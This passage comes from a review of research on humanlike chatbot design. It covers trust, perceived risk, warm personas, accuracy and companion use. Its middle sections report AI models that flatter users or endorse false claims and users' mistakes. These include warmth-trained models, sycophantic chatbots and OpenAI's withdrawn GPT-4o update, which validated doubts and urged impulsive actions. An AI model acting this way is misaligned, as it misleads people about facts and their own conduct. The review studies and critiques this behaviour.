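| Path from human likeness to perceived risk | Calculation | Change in perceived risk per extra point of human likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | 0.218 × (−0.359) | −0.078 |
| Through affective trust | 0.401 × 0.105 | +0.042 |
| Direct | | +0.120 |
| Total | | +0.084 |

According to the paper's abstract, human likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing both cognitive and affective trust. The regressions support this only for cognitive trust. People with more affective trust, a feeling of warmth, saw slightly more risk in the investment, although that result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and lost significance once the analysis included financial knowledge.

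Reani and colleagues suggest that an emotional tone may sound like a sales pitch, or that almost-human language may be unsettling. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. That habit would produce the positive correlations found among human likeness, affective trust, financial knowledge and perceived risk. It cannot explain why people with more cognitive trust saw less risk, so that link is the most believable part of the chain.

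Even that link might run in the opposite direction, because someone who already thinks an investment is safe may conclude that the adviser who recommended it is competent. Participants gave all these ratings in one session, and Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish what caused what.

The direct path is also less certain than the total. In a further model that takes financial knowledge into account, it seems to disappear, with a coefficient of −0.021. But in the matching regression, this figure describes someone whose knowledge is zero on a scale that starts at one. For a person with average knowledge, the same regression gives

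−0.021 + 0.032 × 3.96 ≈ +0.11.

The paper's other analyses disagree about whether the direct path can be distinguished from zero.

Even if every step were causal, the path through cognitive trust would have little practical effect. Replacing the most machinelike adviser with the most humanlike one would lower perceived risk along that path by only 0.04 points on a seven-point scale (0.572 × 0.070). All the measured variables together explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk. This is understandable because the question was about the recommended investment, which people presumably judged mainly on its own features.

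The study did not measure actual risk either. Reani and colleagues reasonably warn that people may feel safer with a chatbot that can make serious factual errors, but they did not vary the quality of the advice or check whether participants could recognise a bad recommendation.

### People who know little about finance

A humanlike adviser could reassure some people even if it doesn't reassure people on average. Those who know little about investing are the most likely to be reassured, since they have less to go on besides the adviser's manner. Reani and colleagues compared people whose self-rated financial knowledge was one standard deviation below average with people whose self-rated knowledge was one standard deviation above it.

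For the less knowledgeable group, the path through cognitive trust was −0.093 and the direct path was +0.042, which was indistinguishable from zero. For the more knowledgeable group, these paths were −0.060 and +0.161. The path through affective trust comes to roughly +0.03 for both groups. The three paths add up to about −0.02 for the less knowledgeable group and +0.13 for the more knowledgeable group.

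People who considered themselves knowledgeable tended to see more risk when they found the adviser more human, while perceived risk barely differed among those who didn't. This is much weaker than the claim that humanlike design makes novices see less risk, although the path through cognitive trust did lower perceived risk more for novices. The abstract also reports a positive indirect effect for knowledgeable people, but their path through cognitive trust was negative too, only smaller.

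Self-rated knowledge is a doubtful measure of expertise. Some people who rated themselves a six may have been overconfident, and Reani and colleagues note that the question might partly measure self-confidence or familiarity. A short test of financial knowledge would have helped to separate actual knowledge from both.

How powerful a person feels may also matter. Kim and McGill (2011) found that humanlike features on a gambling machine made the gamble seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. If both reactions are common, an experiment that reports only the average could show no effect even if the humanlike features affected almost everyone.

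### A trust game with a chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) provides a much stronger test of whether humanlike design increases trust. Across two studies, 3,500 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first study, with 1,100 people, examined how human the chatbot seemed. The second was an experiment on its design, with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

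The experiment varied the chatbot's presentation and sociability separately. Humanlike presentation meant a human emoji, a local first name, an informal style and replies that varied in speed and length. With humanlike sociability, the chatbot showed warmth and empathy, asked social follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. Participants always knew they were talking to an AI.

The chatbot with both sets of cues seemed more human than the plainest version by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. It did not seem significantly more intelligent or competent.

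Participants then played a trust game, which economists use to measure trust by what people do with money. Each player had 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. If a player sent 60 points, the chatbot received 180. The player would finish with 40 + 90 = 130 points if the chatbot returned half, but only 40 if it returned nothing.

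The amount people sent was practically identical for the most and least humanlike chatbots (*d* = 0.002). A non-significant difference often means only that a study was too small, as with the financial adviser, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also used equivalence testing. They set the smallest effect they would consider important at *d* = 0.20 in either direction, then tested separately whether the data ruled out effects as large as +0.20 and −0.20. If the data rule out both, researchers can conclude that any effect is too small to be important by that standard.

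With about 598 people in each group, the standard error of *d* is

√(1/598 + 1/598) ≈ 0.058.

The result is therefore about 3.4 standard errors below +0.20 and 3.5 above −0.20. Each test requires 1.65, so the result clearly passes both. The 90% interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.10, inside the chosen limits, and rules out even a fairly small average effect on this measure.

Self-reported trust in the chatbot did not rise significantly overall either, so the null result is less likely to be a quirk of the game.

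However, the game measures only whether players trust the chatbot to be generous, whereas a patient who asks about a drug needs it to be correct. The researchers also told players that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, which gave them a good reason for caution that might have outweighed the effect of a friendly chat. On the other hand, if human likeness mainly makes an assistant seem benevolent, as the Reddit survey suggests, players should have trusted the humanlike chatbot more in this game.

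Users did send more messages to the most humanlike chatbot than to the plainest one (*d* = 0.25). Part of the difference may be due to the humanlike chatbot's follow-up questions, which invite replies. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues add that this chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged users to write more too.

Talking to a machine more could expose someone to more harm even if they don't trust it more. A person who asks 12 questions instead of 10 will get 20% more wrong answers on average if the error rate stays the same. This would not count as masking, because their view of the risk per answer has not changed.

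Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not generalize. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food, and trust might work differently when someone wants medical advice or is in crisis. The chatbot communicated only in text, every version used the same model, and the researchers measured reactions immediately after one short chat. They also instructed the chatbot not to deceive people, so the experiment did not test a chatbot that claims to have feelings or a body.

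Because of an upload problem, the researchers never formally filed a preregistration, a public record of the planned analysis, for the main experiment. They report that they followed the plan anyway. All of them worked at Google, which sells chatbots, during the project, though they have released their data for others to check.

### Brazil and Japan

The overall null result could conceal opposite effects in different countries. Brazilian participants who used a more humanlike chatbot reported more trust in it, more interest in using it again and a stronger sense that it could be a friend. Japanese participants who used the version with humanlike presentation but little sociability reported less of all three.

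Schimmelpfennig and colleagues speculate that Japanese users' familiarity with humanlike machines may make them more alert to inauthenticity. That would reverse the common idea that Japanese people are especially open to humanlike robots. But people in Japan, like those in Egypt and India, did not find the chatbot with both sets of cues significantly more human, so it is hard to attribute the Japanese reaction to human likeness. An inconsistent reply speed or a misplaced emoji might simply have annoyed people.

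The country results are also exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect an effect of about *d* = 0.40 reliably but not a typical one. The paper compares three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes

3 × 6 × 6 = 108 comparisons.

About five of these would be significant by chance if the designs had no effect. Several Brazilian results point in the same direction, which makes them more convincing than a single finding, but people who like a chatbot tend to rate it highly on all these questions.

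The first study provides better evidence that people in different countries rate the same chatbot differently. The chatbot's average score for human likeness was 3.98 out of 5 across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, compared with 3.29 across Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Some of this gap may reflect how people in each country use rating scales or how well the chatbot handled each language. A humanlike redesign also wouldn't necessarily increase trust in countries where people find chatbots more human.

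The Brazilian and Japanese results are a reason to test the masking argument again by repeating the experiment with larger national samples, but they do not yet justify separate safety rules for the two countries.

### Warmth makes a chatbot seem human, competence earns trust

The humanlike chatbot did not seem more competent, which may explain why people did not trust it more. Kadambi and colleagues tested warmth and competence separately by instructing a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each, and 58 people tried all nine combinations. Another 57 people tried nine combinations of cognitive empathy and affective empathy (appearing to share the user's feelings).

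The table gives the change on a seven-point scale when a trait rose from its minimal to its maximal level.

| Trait | How human the chatbot seemed | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Warmth had by far the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, but competence had by far the largest effect on trust. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without making people trust it more. Most of these changes happened between the minimal and medium levels, so making an already friendly chatbot extremely friendly added little.

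Warmth did increase trust a little, as the masking argument requires. But some of that increase may have come from perceived competence, because the warmest chatbot also seemed 0.40 points more competent than the coldest one. When Kadambi and colleagues raised the chatbot's competence, perceived competence rose by 2.97 points and trust by 2.31, or 0.78 points of trust per point of perceived competence. At that rate, the extra 0.40 points would account for about 0.31 of the 0.60-point increase in trust from warmth, or roughly half. This is only a rough estimate, since raising competence also made the chatbot seem warmer.

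People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it was friendly. That is worrying however warmth works, because a friendlier tone does not make an answer about biology or history more accurate. The effect of competence is less worrying, because it is sensible to trust a more capable chatbot. That trust would be misplaced if the chatbot only sounded capable, and this experiment did not measure whether its answers were right.

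The study's design probably made these effects larger. Each participant encountered both cold and warm chatbots in the same session, which made the contrast obvious, and a chatbot deliberately set to minimal competence is worse than most real products. The participants' average age was 21. Kadambi and colleagues also asked about general trust, not perceived risk.

The chatbot also seemed more human when people discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history (4.09 against 3.32 in the warmth and competence group), but again they trusted it about equally in both cases.

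The distinction between warmth and competence may also help explain why the chatbot results differ from the meta-analysis of robots, in which humanlike design clearly increased trust. The humanlike robots also seemed more intelligent, perhaps because a body with hands and eyes suggests abilities that a first name and an emoji don't.

### Seeing a machine as human and making it humanlike

In the financial experiment, people who found the adviser more human tended to trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. But changing the adviser's design had no detectable effect on either kind of trust. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with a robot.

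Their participants watched videos of Pepper, a commercial humanoid, taking part in a shell game, where a player guesses which of three shells hides an object. In the humanlike version, the robot had a name, spoke and moved its head. In the plain version, it had no name and showed its answers on a tablet. One experiment, with 155 people, varied whether the robot guessed correctly three times out of four or only once. The other, with 157 people, varied whether it helped a human player win or misled them and gloated.

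A more accurate or more helpful robot earned more trust, but the humanlike version did not earn significantly more than the plain one. People who found the robot more human did rate it as more trustworthy, though, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.27. These experiments were small and could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.45 or larger, so they cannot rule out a modest increase in trust from the name, voice and movement.

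They also used "warmth" to mean more than a friendly tone. The cold robot deliberately gave the player bad advice, so the player had good reason not to trust it.

Perceived human likeness and trust can go together even if humanlike design does not cause trust. Lonely people may be inclined both to see a machine as human and to trust it, and enthusiastic users may rate it highly on both. Good performance can also make a machine seem human. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of participants placed the chatbot towards the "conscious" end of a scale, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not. They more often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). Software sorted the open answers with only moderate accuracy,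 so those percentages are approximate.

A chatbot that understands questions and stays on topic generally works better. People who call it humanlike for that reason may trust it more because it works well, and a more human profile picture would not have the same effect.

The two large experiments make it possible to check roughly how misleading the correlation is. The most humanlike chatbot in the six-country experiment raised perceived human likeness by about 0.32 standard deviations. If the correlation in the financial study were entirely causal and applied there too, cognitive trust should have risen by

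0.32 × 0.39 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations,

and affective trust by about 0.19. Both figures lie above the top of the 90% interval for the trust game, which was 0.10. The two studies measured trust in different ways, so this is not a precise test, but it suggests that the survey correlation exaggerates what a designer could achieve by adding humanlike cues.

Some studies lack the comparison needed to tell whether seeming human made people trust a chatbot more. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality while they talked to it. They trusted it 0.28 points more than they had said they trusted AI in general. Nobody used a version without the adjustable personality, so the higher trust might have come from having control over the personality, from a pleasant hour with a capable chatbot, or from the chatbot seeming human.

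Adding humanlike behaviour can make a chatbot seem less human. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed a behaviour associated with companionship, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions of its own or using terms of endearment. In a study of 628 Americans, people liked these chatbots less than plainer ones and had less cognitive trust in them. A larger study of 3,646 people in Britain, India, Nigeria and the United States confirmed both results and found that the companionable chatbots seemed less human.

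These behaviours may have seemed out of place because some of the conversations were about factual questions, where it is odd for a chatbot to call the user "honey". The raters were also reading someone else's conversation. A remark that sounds cloying to an onlooker might comfort the person it was meant for, so Anthis and colleagues describe their finding as an aversion among third parties. Women, older people and infrequent users of AI reacted more negatively than others. People who regularly use companion chatbots probably differ a lot from the average rater, and the study cannot show whether the same language would make them feel safe.

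## Warm personas and wrong answers

Most of the experiments so far tested whether humanlike cues change people's opinion of a machine that works equally well with or without those cues. But a persona can also make a chatbot less accurate without making its users more careful, which hides a risk.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer and found that error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. Other researchers have since disputed that warmth caused the increase. There is more consistent evidence that users often rate an agreeable chatbot at least as highly as a more accurate one.

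### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies. The new replies were more empathetic, informal and validating, but the researchers instructed GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, meaning they trained the finished models a little further on these new examples. The models were 2024 versions of Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

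Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions.

| Test | Questions | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 500 | 4.9 |

The plain average of these four figures is 6.8 points. The 7.4 comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tests, in which warmth multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^0.427, or about 1.53. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. By that estimate, warmth would raise the lowest rate to about 6% and the highest to about 45%.

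In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) of the same title, most models answer that coughing won't stop a heart attack, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

People who want comfort often mention how they feel, so the researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user sounded sad, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

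Warm models also had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it might be London. Their error rate was about 7 points higher even without such a suggestion, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect greater sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of the truth.

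Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) used a larger figure in publicity for the study, announcing that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate". The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points. Those figures presumably describe the worst combinations of model, test and message, since the average rise in errors on plain questions was below 9 points in every test. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), that sadness nearly doubled the gap, but the journal version puts the increase at 60%.

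### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran several checks.

| Check | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and maths tests | Nearly unchanged, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge | Fine-tuning made the models less capable overall |
| Harmful requests | Warm and original models refused at similar rates | Fine-tuning weakened the models' safeguards |
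| Length of answers | Warm answers were shorter, but errors still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length | Shorter answers simply left out correct information |
| Training three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations | Errors rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell, by up to 13 | Any fine-tuning on these conversations would cause the errors |
| Instructing three models to be warm, without fine-tuning | Smaller and less consistent losses | The problem arises only through fine-tuning |

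The cold rewrites, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, are the most important check, but an imperfect one. They may differ from the warm rewrites in more than warmth. The researchers also had to train the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one to keep it stable, so it had less opportunity to deteriorate.

The warm rewrites may also have contained errors, in which case some of the models' errors would come from inaccurate training data. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals. If 6% of all the rewrites had distorted the facts, a sample of 50 would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of including none of them.

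Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of the data had warm rewrites of the chatbot's replies, and another kept the original replies. Both teams tested trivia, common falsehoods and medicine. Averaged across those tests and Shi's three models, accuracy fell by 5.9 points after warm training and 6.3 points after training on the original replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

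This shows that a loss of accuracy after warm training doesn't prove that warmth caused it. But it doesn't explain why warm and cold training had such different effects in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and only small models, so general damage from fine-tuning may have hidden any effect of tone. Their tests on falsehoods and medicine were also multiple-choice, which gives a model less room to soften or dodge an unwelcome fact than a written answer would.

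Some of their own results suggest that tone can affect accuracy without fine-tuning. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, using the earlier study's wording, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Some of that fall may be due to the marking, which looked for an exact match and might have penalised chattier answers. The same instruction halved Llama-8b's medical reasoning score but raised its maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt helped it to reason.

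Warmth most likely causes some of the errors, with the share depending on the model, the task and the training data. A better test would be to train the same large models on original, warm and cold replies, then compare their written answers.

### Whether users notice

Ibrahim and colleagues tested only models, so they did not measure whether users would become more cautious. Other experiments suggest they might not.

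The simplest test is to keep the wrong answer the same and vary the chatbot's manner. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people used an AI health assistant that gave false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. By contrast, humanlike design made no difference in the large trust-game experiment. The results may differ because judging a health claim is unlike judging whether a chatbot will share money.

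Some versions of the assistant also had a button for checking its answers, and nearly half of the people who had this option used it. Trust fell only among those people, some of whom may have been more sceptical to begin with. A small warning icon alone did not reduce trust.

Sycophancy can have a much larger effect on people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models sided with users. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of Reddit posts where forum members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

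The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Many participants described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

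In another of the experiments, with 804 people and imaginary conflicts, the researchers varied the chatbot's tone separately from its agreement with the user. Agreement again made people surer they were right, but a warm, humanlike tone had no detectable effect on their judgement. So a pleasant tone may be fairly harmless in this respect, unless the training that produces it also makes the model more agreeable. Changing a sycophantic chatbot's tone without changing what it endorses would probably not help.

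These experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones. They had no neutral chatbot because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, so part of the difference in ratings could come from people disliking criticism. In addition, the Reddit verdicts are moral opinions, which are harder to call right or wrong than answers about medicine.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with clearer answers in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix faulty programs with the help of two chatbots. The two behaved similarly, except that one was sycophantic and endorsed the students' misconceptions, while the other corrected them. The students relied more often on bad advice from the sycophantic chatbot and produced worse programs with it. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed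 no difference.

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (*d* = 2.32). Some people also notice it unprompted. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of the online discussions it analysed, although other users welcomed sycophancy. The students may have missed it because they were busy with a difficult task and did not know enough to tell that the chatbot was agreeing with a mistake. A novice seeking medical or legal advice would be in a similar position.

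### A test with a 2026 model

The models in the original warmth study are now two years old, and newer ones might resist pressure from users better. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a model from this year. They changed its persona only through instructions, without fine-tuning. One persona put accuracy first while remaining respectful, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions.

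The researchers had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answers to questions about common falsehoods. The accurate persona was right 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the most sycophantic persona 9%. The baseline therefore made more than twice as many errors as the accurate persona.

About 400 people then each used one of the four personas to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They rated the accurate persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The most sycophantic persona did not get significantly lower ratings than the baseline.

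This is close to the masking condition, because errors and trust were measured for the same personas. But people had conversations about opinions and emails, which gave them little chance to catch a factual mistake, and they didn't rate the wrong answers. The persona also didn't significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their emails were. Each study had only about 50 people per persona, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the baseline and the sycophantic personas.

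Together, these experiments suggest that users have little protection from an agreeable chatbot that is often wrong. They don't show how much a warmth-trained model would change users' estimates of risk, because none of them had users try the models from Ibrahim's study and estimate how likely an answer was to be wrong.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed the gap between user approval and quality. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

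The way companies train chatbots partly explains this. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an automated system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

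OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the update. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The case shows that user approval can lead a company to release a worse model. It is weaker evidence about warm personas, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish error rates for the two versions. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on chatbots' speech habits, recommends testing a new persona in the field where people will use it, for factual accuracy and for agreement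 with false beliefs.

### Training for warmth and accuracy together

A doctor can be kind while telling a patient something unwelcome, so there is no obvious reason a chatbot must choose between warmth and accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm causes errors. They suggest rewarding both qualities in training, or using examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists.

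Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that warmth and accuracy can be combined. They built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. Every reply was warm in one version, while in the other the tone depended on the situation: direct for maths, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm when the user might be seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. The table shows the changes averaged across their three models.

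| Outcome (change in percentage points) | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −15 | +2 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | +0.4 | +2.9 |

With suitable examples, even training models to be warm on every subject barely reduced their factual accuracy. But it made them much more likely to contradict, under pressure, what they otherwise treated as true. Matching the tone to the subject prevented this on average, although the results varied widely between models. Even the models trained this way were still sycophantic, echoing the user's opinion more than 90% of the time.

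The training set also included much the same kinds of question as the tests. A company building a companion chatbot can't match its training so closely to what users will ask. In a single preliminary run, the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to reward empathy, and the model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

Choosing a tone by subject is harder in real conversations, where someone may ask for help with a maths problem while saying how stupid they feel. Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to their test questions and found that the models became more honest under pressure but usually worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama-8b's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred upset users to crisis services instead of answering.

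Even if developers can build a chatbot that is both kind and accurate, users may not experience it that way. Naveed and Fain told their accurate persona to be respectful, but people still found it less respectful than the other three. A developer choosing among the four by user ratings alone would have rejected the most accurate one.

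## Attachment, disclosure and long-term use

Some hazards of chatbots build up over weeks, such as a growing record of private conversations or a reluctance to stop using the chatbot, so single-session experiments mostly miss them. Longer trials show that a chatbot built to seek a relationship makes people somewhat more attached to it, but they have found little average effect on mental health. A humanlike voice doesn't reliably worsen these outcomes.

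### Telling a machine personal things

A machine can obtain personal information without seeming very human. In an experiment published in 2000, Youngme Moon had a computer reveal something about itself before it asked a question. For example, it explained that users rarely needed its full processing speed, then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People gave more intimate answers to this computer than to one that only asked questions, apparently because they were following the social rule that people should respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own.

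Human likeness may add to this effect. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, cite a 2020 experiment by Ischen and co-authors as evidence that humanlike agents increase disclosure. Participants in that experiment perceived a humanlike chatbot as more human than a machinelike one, and this perception was associated with fewer privacy concerns and more disclosure. The masking argument predicts this sequence, but this is another mediation analysis, so the reduced concern may not have caused the extra disclosure.

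People can also be more open when they believe a machine is listening. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer with a human face and voice. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person did. A chatbot can produce both effects if it talks like a friend and users assume that no person is listening.

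The longer trials suggest that humanlike design makes only a small difference to disclosure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), British adults rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with a chatbot they used for a month. The average was 68 out of 100, and relationship-seeking versions scored only 2.5 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people disclosed more when they typed to a chatbot than when they spoke to it. Typing is more private in a shared room, which may matter more than how human the chatbot sounds.

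The actual risk depends on what happens to the conversations afterwards. Character.ai, which lets people chat with characters modelled on celebrities and fictional figures, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale of its assets. They said the data included sensitive chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

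Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The buyer will receive chat histories so that users can continue their conversations, but it will not receive the accounts of users under 18. Character.ai denies that it is selling to a data buyer. Excluding minors presumably depends on how well the company can identify them, since a child who gave a false age may look like an adult in its records.

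A character's kindness did not affect who would end up owning the transcript. If that kindness made people think their secrets were safer, it hid a risk. But nobody knows how likely users thought a sale was, so it's unclear how far they underestimated the risk.

Home robots can also collect information that nobody chose to give them. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that images taken by test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had appeared in online groups after contractors received them for labelling. The manufacturer, iRobot, said these were development machines whose users had agreed to share data.

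A robot doesn't need to look human to invade someone's privacy. A robot vacuum cleaner can do so without a face. But a face could affect whether people notice the danger. Someone may feel unobserved when a robot turns its eyes away, even if it has another camera in its chest. A visible lens is a more accurate sign that the robot may be watching. People might prefer friendly eyes to the blank black faces that reminded some people of security cameras, but friendly eyes wouldn't reduce what the robot records.

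### The benefits of company

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, the chatbot kept reducing loneliness over a week of use. People expected less relief than they got, so some may be avoiding a product that would help them.

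Humanlike design seems to contribute to this benefit. De Freitas and colleagues compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot limited to basic tasks. Feeling heard explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. A developer who removed all warmth to prevent attachment might therefore also remove much of the comfort.

These experiments measured loneliness before and after conversations. A conversation can relieve loneliness every day without making someone less lonely in the long run.

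Surveys of existing users can't settle whether companion apps help or harm them, because lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. That gap could exist even if the app helped everyone who used it. About 3% of the roughly 1,000 students said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. We can't know what would have happened to those students without it, but their reports are a reason to consider benefits as well as harms.

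De Freitas and colleagues note that meta-analyses found no significant reduction in loneliness from robot pets, though some studies of older adults were more encouraging. Robots may be better at helping people keep up a useful habit. In 2008 Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal reported a trial in which 45 people trying to lose weight recorded their diet and exercise with a small robot coach, a computer or a paper log. Those with the robot, which had a face and made eye contact, kept going for nearly twice as long as those with the paper log. Attachment was useful here because the activity was good for them, whereas attachment to an app that does nothing for its user would only waste time.

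### Four weeks of text or voice

Fang's trial tested whether a more humanlike chatbot makes people lonelier or more dependent over a month. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also had some people discuss personal matters, some impersonal ones and some whatever they liked.

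The table compares each voice with text after adjusting for daily time spent with the chatbot. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use, and the paper describes its scale inconsistently.

| Outcome | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness, compared with text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
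| Emotional dependence, compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

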